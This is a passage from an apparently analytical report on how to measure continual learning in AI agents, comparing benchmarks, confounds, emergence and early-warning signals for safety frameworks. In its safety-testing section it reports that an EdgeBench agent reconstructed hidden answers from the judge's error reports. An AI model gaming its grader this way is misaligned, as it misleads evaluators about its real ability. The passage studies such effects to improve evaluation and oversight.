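Such a log also stores sensitive information. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a paper on memory in personal assistants, warns that these assistants may retain private details and rely on outdated information about a user. Keeping frozen copies for monitoring makes this worse, because a copy from March still contains what a customer asked the shop to delete in May.

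Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, describes how an attacker copied records of coding sessions that the company was allowed to use for training. The records came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on privacy mode, but a few contained passwords or similar credentials, which helped the attacker get into other systems. The shop could reduce this risk by writing its fixed tasks with invented customers and keeping detailed logs for only a few weeks, but it would then be less able to investigate slow changes.

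Users may also change how they use the agent as its performance changes. If it improves, colleagues may bring it harder questions, and its success rate may fall. If it gets worse, the most dissatisfied people may stop using it, and the average rating may rise. Fixed tasks avoid this problem. Randomly assigning users to the current agent or the frozen one also avoids it, though some colleagues would then have to work with the older version. Even in a random comparison, the share of an agent's edits that programmers keep may not reflect quality, because they might keep more edits when the code looks convincing and they check it less carefully.

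Unannounced updates are the hardest obstacle for a customer. If a product changes every five hours, up to 144 versions could come and go between two monthly tests. A daily test of perhaps 20 questions would at least help to date a large change. The shop could also give the same questions to a model whose weights it has downloaded, since nobody else can alter that copy. If both models' scores fall on the same day, the cause is probably the test or the database.

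A hosted model can serve as a frozen control only while its provider keeps it available. Some developers offer dated versions but eventually withdraw them. A business dispute can also remove a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI announced in August that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, then reversed the decision in a new deal with SpaceX. Had the cutoff gone ahead, a customer using one of those models in Cursor as a control would have lost the comparison, even with careful notes and logs.

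## What the tests have in common and what they leave unmeasured

In the main tests, a system works through prepared tasks, a program or a language model marks the results, and the weights usually stay fixed. The tests differ in which parts of continual learning they measure. In this table, "yes" means the test reports a separate number for that part or fully includes the comparison. "Partly" means the part affects the score but has no separate number, or only some of the tasks cover it.

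| Test | Retention | Updating | Transfer | Forgetting | Learning speed | No-experience control | Human comparison | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForgetBench | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| MemoryAgentBench | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Continual Learning Bench | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| AgentCL | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | – | – |
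| SkillLearnBench | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| ContinualSkillBench | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| PATH-Bench | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| EBR-bench | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Partly | – | Partly | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| EdgeBench | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | – |
| Continual Learning Exam | Partly | – | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
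| PAST-Bench | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |

Only three rows have a separate score for knowledge updating, although facts change in almost any long job. In both rows with weight updates, the updated models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. No test includes both a full no-experience control and people doing the same work, so it is hard to compare an agent's gain from experience with a person's. EBR-bench comes closest to including both.

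Two tests with "yes" in the same column may still measure different things. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns against comparing scores across papers, because the tests rarely use the same context length, amount of retrieved text or amount of compute.

### Why EBR-bench and EdgeBench disagreed

On July 1, 2026, Epoch AI reported that models hardly improved at Earthborne Rangers with practice, and that it saw no evidence their ability to learn on the fly had grown over the past year. Six days later, *EdgeBench* reported large improvements within 12 hours and a learning speed that doubled every three months. Both studies tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's use of a game doesn't explain the difference, because average scores also rose on EdgeBench's eight games.

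Feedback is part of the explanation. An EdgeBench agent can submit its work hundreds of times and get a score or comments each time. In EBR-bench, an agent had at most 24 practice games and had to work out for itself which achievements counted. Epoch AI didn't make this clearer in the instructions until August.

What the agent carries between attempts probably matters more. An EdgeBench agent keeps its files, so if it fixes one part of a program, the fix is still there while it works on the next part. The score stays higher even if the agent has learned nothing it could use elsewhere. In EBR-bench, the board resets after every game and only notes and summaries remain, so the agent has to play well again to keep an improvement.

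EdgeBench measures progress by the best result so far, which can rise through luck alone, while the July version of EBR-bench averaged results over the last fifth of the games.

The conflict over whether newer models learn faster is harder to resolve. EdgeBench measured an eightfold rise in learning speed between September 2025 and April 2026. Epoch had only one to three runs of each model in July and called its estimates noisy, so it could have missed a modest improvement but is unlikely to have missed an eightfold one. But a model also scores higher on EdgeBench's measure if it is better at fixing a program after the judge points out a fault. A model can improve at that without getting better at learning a game from its own notes.

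Both results can be right. EdgeBench showed that agents could use feedback to improve a piece of work, and EBR-bench showed that the same models could not yet use finished attempts to do better on new ones. The evidence doesn't support the broader claims that AI learns quickly from experience or that it can't learn from experience at all. Epoch's October results suggest that models have since begun to improve from one attempt to the next.

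An experiment could test this explanation by making EBR-bench more like EdgeBench. One group of agents would get the list of scored objectives and a running score, and another could save a game and return to it after a mistake. If only the second group improved, the difference would come mainly from agents keeping their work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a test that combines both kinds of learning. Agents do a series of machine-learning research tasks, each with many rounds of experiments, and the researchers measure how earlier tasks affect the agent's starting point, exploration and final result.

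### Ruling out longer context and extra computing

An agent with memory usually also gets more text to read and more computing, either of which could raise its score. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October 2026, sets out four comparisons that separate these effects:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same agent, reset before the task | The model could already do the task |
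| The full history in the context | Any benefit comes from having more history to read |
| Search over a fixed collection of documents | Ordinary reference material would help as much |
| The same amount of computing without the memory | The benefit comes from extra reasoning |

Continual Learning Bench includes the first two but doesn't equalise compute. A clear gain over a reset copy may not show which part of the agent produced it, because a reset can remove the conversation, the state of the agent's tools and its stored memories all at once. For stored memories, the paper suggests switching off writing, switching off reading and clearing the store, each separately.

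The amount of text an agent may read can substantially affect its accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, raising a search system's reading limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy from 35% to 44% when it answered questions from the same stored history. If two memory systems have different limits, a gap of that size is weak evidence that one manages memory better.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) applies stricter controls to a 12-round series of code repairs. It compares agents that never update their memory, agents with one shared memory, and agents whose retrieval has the same capacity but a different scope. When the proposed skills, the decisions to accept them, and the completed tasks were held fixed, the scope of retrieval alone determined whether a locally useful skill raised or lowered overall performance.

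Giving every model the same limit isn't always fair either. In EBR-bench, Claude Fable 5 did better with a long context and GPT-5.5 with a shorter one, so any single setting would have put one of them at a disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ even more, as reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

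It is better to publish results at several budgets. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on organisations of AI agents, did this for 49 EdgeBench tasks, with four runs of each task at each of four budgets, or 784 runs in all. But it kept EdgeBench's rule of counting the best result so far, so luck can still raise its curves.

### Tests that more context can pass

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, argues that researchers have focused too much on managing context and preventing forgetting. It defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. It distinguishes change in *space*, which brings new kinds of task, from change in *time*, where the task stays the same but the world around it shifts. Those shifts can come from slow trends, sudden changes of fact or the agent's own actions.

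The paper has an experiment for each of these four cases. For change in space, a model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved the financial score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above the original model on all three tasks.

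GEPA scored highest on the changed Wikipedia facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It had been tuned only on the changed facts, so the tuning did not penalize errors on the others. The paper calls the opposite failure, being unable to replace outdated knowledge, "catastrophic memorizing".

On slow trends, GEPA and ACE, which keeps a written playbook, both got worse at predicting share prices in future years. GEPA mostly added generic advice about financial analysis. Self-distillation did better, but few future years were left to test on by the time it reached 62%, so that figure may partly reflect how the market moved in those years.

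Written lessons did help when the agent's own actions changed its surroundings. In a simulated Gmail, an agent might create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to an email. On such three-step chains, ACE's written lessons raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40%, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. These results don't show whether written lessons or fine-tuning works better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent's successes.

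The researchers conclude that prompting alone is not enough in most of these settings and that "actual learning" is needed. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because none of their eight methods gives the model the full history or lets it search the documents. The 500 changed facts at each stage would fit in many models' contexts, and a model that could look them up would probably answer most of the questions without forgetting anything else.

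The distinction is still useful for judging tests. If one earlier record contains the answer, as in MemoryAgentBench's single-fact questions, an agent with enough context can pass by finding and rereading that record. Such a test measures access to experience, which is valuable, but it doesn't require the agent to work out anything general.

The share-price task is different because no single filing contains the lesson. Each filing has 10,000 to 13,000 tokens, so even a million-token context would hold at most 100 of them, and the agent has to find a weak pattern across many more. A good test of learning would spread its lesson over more records than fit in the context. An agent could still pass such a test with fixed weights if it worked out the pattern and wrote it down.

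### Short sequences and few repetitions

These tests are short. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has 120 problems, or four days' work if the shop's agent answers 30 questions a day. EdgeBench's longest runs lasted 72 hours, on 18 tasks with two models. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) similarly note in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most reported gains from methods that automatically improve agents come from a single round of improvement on a fixed benchmark, whereas a deployed agent would go through many rounds.

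An experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* shows how misleading a short test can be. An agent using Mem0 stored memories from up to 256 training conversations and answered the same 50 questions at several points along the way:

| Training conversations | Gain over a reset copy, in points |
|---|---|
| 64 | +7.1 |
| 128 | −10.4 |
| 256 | −13.9 |

A test that stopped after 64 conversations would have shown successful learning. The agent's memories filled less than half of the 8,192 tokens available, so it hadn't run out of space. Periodically merging the memories cut the store by about half, but there was still a final loss. These figures are averages over three orderings of the conversations. Pooling them with three more runs reduced the early gain to 3.2 points and the final loss to 11.6.

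Few tests include a real delay between learning and testing. ForgetBench counts later edits and PATH-Bench counts later tasks, but neither includes days of waiting. This may not matter much for an agent with fixed weights, because a notes file doesn't fade with time. But a note that says "the migration is next Monday" becomes wrong as time passes, even if the agent learns nothing new. The paper therefore recommends reporting the delay separately from the number of later updates, their similarity to the original lesson and whether they contradict it.

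The tests repeat few runs because long runs are expensive. EdgeBench ran each model three times per task, which can be enough for a fairly stable average over 134 tasks, but the Continual Learning Exam ran each system only once in each condition.

Almost nothing is known publicly about how frontier models would do on these tests if their weights changed as they worked. Asawa and colleagues want to add such systems to Continual Learning Bench and are relying on other researchers to contribute them. Short tests may be especially misleading for these systems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* predicts that new learning does little damage until the load on the weights that store it passes a critical level, and then starts to overwrite old knowledge. That level depends on the kind of memory and on how the system writes to it. If the prediction is right, a system could pass a test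 of a few hundred updates and fail after a year of use.

### Safety tests after learning

None of the tests in the table repeats an ordinary safety test after the agent has learned. PAST-Bench comes closest, with a scenario that checks whether an assistant follows a privacy rule it learned in an earlier session. Repeating a safety test would check whether the assistant still follows rules it already had, such as refusing to help someone break into a computer, after months of unrelated work.

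There is some reason to expect an agent's behavior to change as it learns. One EdgeBench agent learned to reconstruct the hidden answers from the judge's error reports, but the run ended before it could be seen whether the agent would do the same on another task. An agent that keeps its notes might save the method as a useful skill. A tester could give the same harmful requests, access limits, and opportunities to cheat to three copies of an agent: a fresh one, one that has done ordinary work, and one that has worked on tasks where cheating was rewarded.

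Dangerous abilities need a different retest, because a model that fails at a task on its first attempt may succeed after practice. Testers could adapt EBR-bench's comparison of a ten-game run with a two-game run by giving a model two attempts at a simulated cyberattack in one run and ten in another, with notes allowed in both. Current safety tests that give a model only a few fresh attempts would miss any improvement from the eight extra attempts.

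Small changes in behaviour could matter and still be hard to detect. Suppose an agent complies with 2 of 100 harmful requests when fresh and 8 of 100 after six months of work. Its refusal rate has fallen only from 98% to 92%, but it gives four times as many harmful answers. With 100 requests, that difference is only about twice the typical sampling error, so a tester would need several hundred requests to be confident that the agent had changed.

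## Which measurements would give early warning of a general ability

An agent can score well on retention or transfer because people designed a good learning procedure for that kind of work. Cursor's coding agent, for example, improves from use through rewards that engineers wrote for programming. An agent has a general ability to learn on the job if it improves from experience in an unfamiliar field without a procedure designed for that field, keeps what it learns, revises it when the facts change and applies it to other tasks.

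Suppose the online shop moves its data agent to the legal department, with no new training and no advice on what to write down. Three months later, the agent handles supplier contracts better than a fresh copy does. It has stopped using a clause that a new law made invalid, and its work on contracts helps it learn insurance claims processing faster than the copy does. An agent that could do this in almost any department would have the general ability.

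### Two scales for the ability

*Continual Learning Exam* sorts learning agents into five tiers, each of which requires everything in the tiers before it:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| T1 | Learns by fixed rules about what to save, when to update and how to reuse it |
| T2 | Makes those decisions itself within one family of tasks, and checks what it has learned |
| T3 | Adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields, and keeps and transfers useful knowledge |
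| T4 | Designs its own investigations of a research problem that someone else sets |
| T5 | Chooses which research problems to pursue |

T3 is close to the general ability defined above. The paper places products such as Claude Cowork and Codex at T1 with early signs of T2, because their memory workflows are fixed but the agent has some choice about what to keep.

The tiers mainly describe who makes the decisions about learning, and they don't specify how well a system must perform to reach each one. An agent could decide for itself what to save and save the wrong things. Systems also may not reach the tiers in order, since a model could be good at designing experiments and still start each project without the lessons of the last one.

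*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth 10 points each, using tasks adapted from human psychological tests. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, tested with tasks such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. GPT-4 scored 27 points overall and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for memory storage. GPT-5 also got zero on a one-point reasoning task that involves working out an unstated rule from feedback.

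Hendrycks and colleagues' official page still listed only those two models in August 2026. Todd predicted in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 would do better in an agent harness, especially on memory, but did not measure this.

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not be satisfied with a higher score that came from a harness. They call long contexts and document search "capability contortions", meaning strengths that hide a weakness elsewhere, and suggest that real long-term memory might involve continually adjusting the weights. They may be right about human-like memory, but the distinction matters less for early warning, because an agent that becomes good at breaking into computers is dangerous whether it stores what it learned in its weights or in a text file.

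They also warn that a system could score 90 overall with zero for memory storage, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks equal weights are a mistake for the same reason. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that a single zero pulls down sharply. GPT-5's four working-memory scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 have an ordinary average of 43.8, but their geometric average is only 1.9 (after replacing the zero with a tiny number). If the zero rose to 5, the ordinary average would rise to 45 and the geometric average to 28. The geometric average exposes gaps well, but it would suggest a breakthrough when very little had changed.

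Google DeepMind researchers have proposed another set of ten faculties and a procedure for testing them (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). At the same time, the company announced a public contest to build the tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Early warning is possible only if something measurable changes before the ability appears. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that this always happens. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

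In one of their examples, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, but a later model, PaLM, succeeded with a similar design and far more training. A flat score therefore isn't good evidence that continual learning needs a new mechanism, though the researchers who think it does may be right.

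Wei and colleagues also found techniques that hurt small models but helped large ones. Instruction tuning, for example, lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at a much larger scale. Memory tools could follow the same pattern, so a tool that adds nothing to today's agents might help later ones a lot.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that strict scoring creates most of these jumps. If a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins it, then:

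success on the whole task = (success per step)²⁰

| Success per step | Whole task completed | Average number of failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

As an agent gets better at individual steps, the number of tasks it completes stays near zero and then rises rapidly, while the number of steps it fails falls steadily. Small tests make the rise look more sudden because they can miss rare successes. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, a test of 100 tasks with 20 steps each has about a 31% chance of recording no successes. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes.

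Their evidence fits the formula fairly well. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which give full marks or none.

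Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. They thought this didn't fully explain the sudden jumps in performance, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that multiple-choice scoring also hides gradual progress, since a model may assign increasing probability to the right option before choosing it.

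### What later work found

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested that response in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared each model's test scores with its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On MMLU, on a similar Chinese exam and on two sets of mathematics problems, the models scored close to chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the right option instead of marking answers right or wrong. But scores climbed gradually after the threshold, which would leave some time to react.

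*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained in the same way from different random starting points fell into two groups on an addition task, even under a continuous measure, so chance can affect which training runs produce an ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same point in training, so any one scoring rule is unlikely to explain the change.

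Schaeffer and colleagues' method for finding jumps in BIG-Bench can also miss some. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump, but it falls below the method's threshold.

Strict scoring probably explains many of the early examples, but not all, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests trusting a claimed jump more if it still appears when the metric, prompt and test questions are changed, and if someone can identify a mechanism behind it.

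Testers should record partial progress wherever they can. For learning, they can score separately whether an agent preserves a lesson, retrieves it, uses it and gets a better result. If each step succeeds half the time, the agent benefits from 6% of its lessons. At 80% it benefits from 41%, and at 95% from 81%. The separate scores would show progress while the overall benefit still looked negligible.

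However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns of hindsight bias, because researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Partial credit also doesn't reduce the practical change. If a cyberattack needs 20 successful steps, its victims are affected by whether the whole attack works, and the chance of that still rises from 12% to 82%.

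### Gain and first attempts

One promising signal is that newer generations of models improve more with experience than older ones, while first-attempt scores stay level. Better prior knowledge would normally raise first-attempt scores too, so this pattern suggests that the newer models are better at learning.

First-attempt scores rarely stay the same from one model to the next. In July, Epoch AI found that newer models scored higher on their first attempts at Earthborne Rangers but did not improve with practice. If first-attempt scores and gains from practice both rise, testers can compare models with matching first scores, although those models may still differ in knowledge.

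A false alarm would most likely come from training for the test. Epoch thinks focused training could plausibly improve performance at Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and that AI companies haven't made it a priority. A company that trained a model on repeated card games could teach it which details of such games to write down. The model's gain on EBR-bench would then rise, but the model might be no better at learning contract law. A second test in an unrelated field would help distinguish such a gain from a general ability, provided the developer didn't know in advance which field the testers would choose.

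### Notes compared with an expert's guide

As agents get better at working out lessons for themselves, their own notes should become nearly as useful as an expert's guide. SkillLearnBench's formula for the share of the gap closed can measure this, with the agent's notes in place of the learned skill and the expert's guide in place of the human-written skill.

Suppose a model completes 7 objectives with no notes, 9 with its own and 15 with the guide. Its notes provide 2/8, or 25%, of the guide's benefit. If a later model scores 7, 13 and 15, its notes provide 75%, and the improvement must come from better notes or better use of them.

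The ratio gives a false alarm when a model no longer needs help. A model that scores 14 without notes, 15 with its own notes and 16 with the guide gets 50%, although its notes add only one objective. A weak guide also raises the ratio, so Epoch's change to a more detailed guide in late July would have lowered it for a model whose notes hadn't changed. Testers should therefore publish all three scores and keep the guide fixed. They could also give the notes to a different model, since notes that help another model must contain some knowledge of the game.

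The score with the guide may rise even earlier. If agents learn to use good notes before they learn to write them, the guide's benefit will grow first, and the remaining obstacle will be the quality of their own notes.

### Delay and far transfer

Gains that survive a delay show that an agent has kept what it learned. Notes saved in a file don't fade over time, so a useful test has to fill the delay with other work and change some of the facts. An agent that saves everything may keep its whole gain on the unchanged facts but do worse than a fresh copy of itself on the changed ones, so testers should report the two results separately. Repeating old questions could also falsely suggest a general ability, because the agent may have stored the answers.

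Far transfer, where experience in one field helps in another, would be the strongest evidence for a general ability. It would probably appear late, because an agent has to learn something, keep it and recognise where else it applies. General working habits are a likely cause of false alarms. An agent that has spent a month on refunds may do better at hospital records only because it has learned to use the harness's tools or to put its answers in the expected form. A control agent that spent the month on unrelated work in the same harness would have learned those things too, so comparing the two agents would help rule this out.

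### Scores that rise together

Scores for retention, knowledge updating and transfer would rise together if they all depended on one general ability, but they would also rise together if models were improving at nearly everything. Epoch AI's index of general capability rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

A statistical test can remove much of this common rise. For each model m and each learning test k, a researcher would fit:

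gain(m,k) = a(k) + b(k) × capability(m) + e(m,k)

Here a(k) and b(k) are constants for each test, and e(m,k) is how far the model's gain lies above or below what its general capability predicts. The researcher then checks whether models with a high e on retention also have a high e on updating and transfer. Low correlations among older models and high ones among newer models would suggest that a common ability was forming.

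Using correlations between test scores as an early warning needs far more data than exists. With 20 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance. To show a change between 20 older and 20 newer models, a correlation that started at 0.1 would have to rise to about 0.66. Models from the same company also resemble each other, so 20 models provide less evidence than 20 independent cases would. All the models should take every test in the same harness.

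The calculation can produce a false alarm if two gains use the same stateless run as their baseline, because a baseline that is low by chance raises both gains and makes them look related. Each gain therefore needs its own baseline runs. The calculation can also understate a real effect, because a general learning ability might raise the capability index itself, and the formula would then remove part of the effect it is meant to detect.

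A researcher could also check whether the rate of improvement changes at about the same time on different tests, by fitting each test's scores over time with a line that bends once and checking whether the bends are closer together than chance would produce. A new memory feature in the harness could also make the bends coincide, so this check requires a fixed harness too.

### How much notice the signals would have given

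The period from July to October 2026 provides a rough test of which measurements give early warning. The event to predict is GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on September 2. The model showed only part of the general ability, fast learning within one new game, but this is the clearest sudden advance so far.

| Signal | What testers knew before September 2 | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in EBR-bench | Near zero or negative in late July | None |
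| Own notes compared with a guide | The first guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives | None |
| Delay and far transfer | Separate studies with no trend over time | None |
| Scores rising together | Too few models had taken the same tests | None |
| Earlier ARC-AGI-3 scores | 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24 | 40 days |

The only clear warning came from the same benchmark. ARC Prize had measured only 0.18% for the earlier Opus 4.7, so a score of 30% was a large change. Anyone relying on EBR-bench would have been falsely reassured. On July 7, EdgeBench had reported that learning speed was improving rapidly, which was a hint, but EdgeBench measured progress on a single continuing piece of work.

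ARC Prize expected an intermediate stage in which models would finish the games but need many more moves than people. A slow fall in the number of moves would have been a second warning, but Astra skipped that stage.

The gains of 2 to 5 objectives on EBR-bench, reported in October, came after Astra's result. They could still be an early sign of a broader ability, because an agent must keep lessons through many compactions to improve from one full game to the next. But the gains come from one game, and outsiders depend on Epoch AI's articles to track them.

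Testing only new releases shortens the warning further. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so test results for that series would be about two months apart. Developers could run the same tests on unfinished models during training and see a change sooner.

Other companies' models lagged behind Astra. On ARC Prize's list, which mixes harnesses, models from September range from 3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to almost 100% for Astra, with Grok 4.7 at 10%. A government that missed the signs before Astra therefore still had some time before the ability became widespread.

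### What safety frameworks would need to track

A developer's safety framework sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them, and a system card reports the results for a particular model. An agent can learn after release while its model stays the same, so a promise to test every new model doesn't cover this learning. To cover it, the framework has to name an event that triggers new tests of an unchanged model, such as six months of accumulated notes or a large rise in gain.

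For example, if a model scored at least 10 points higher after ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack than after two, the developer would repeat its full set of security tests on agents with long experience. The developer could then publish both scores in a system card. Government evaluators would also need access to these experienced agents.

DeepMind's paper describes a closely related danger. Inside a company, using a new method to get more out of a model is a deliberate choice, but if outsiders discover one that works through ordinary access, many users may suddenly gain abilities that nobody has safety-tested. A good set of notes or skills could be such a method, because one user's agent can write it and thousands of others can copy it.

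### Why the warning might come too late

Public tests cover released models, but companies have stronger ones internally. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A company may therefore have been using a general learning ability for months before outsiders detect it.

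One reply is that the company can detect a general ability earlier, because it can test the internal model whenever it likes. This helps the public only if the company runs the tests and reports the results. Another reply is that a lead in mathematics doesn't establish a lead in learning. The internal model could have produced the proposed proof without being any better than Astra at retaining lessons from one month to the next. AGI Society makes a similar distinction when it says that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

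Under-elicitation is a more immediate problem, since a test that fails to bring out what a model can do will also delay the warning. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra reached 99.9% in September with preserved reasoning and compaction, but the best score on the standard harness was still 81.2% in December. A tester who used only the standard harness would still not have seen the higher result three months after it was possible.

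Epoch AI's defence of testing models "out of the box" holds for measuring ordinary use but not for early warning, because, as Epoch itself says, more elaborate software could produce higher learning scores. Testers could keep the simple harness to follow the trend and regularly add a run with the best harness they can find. The second run will cause more false alarms, but these are acceptable if testers first respond to an alarm with a stricter test in another field.
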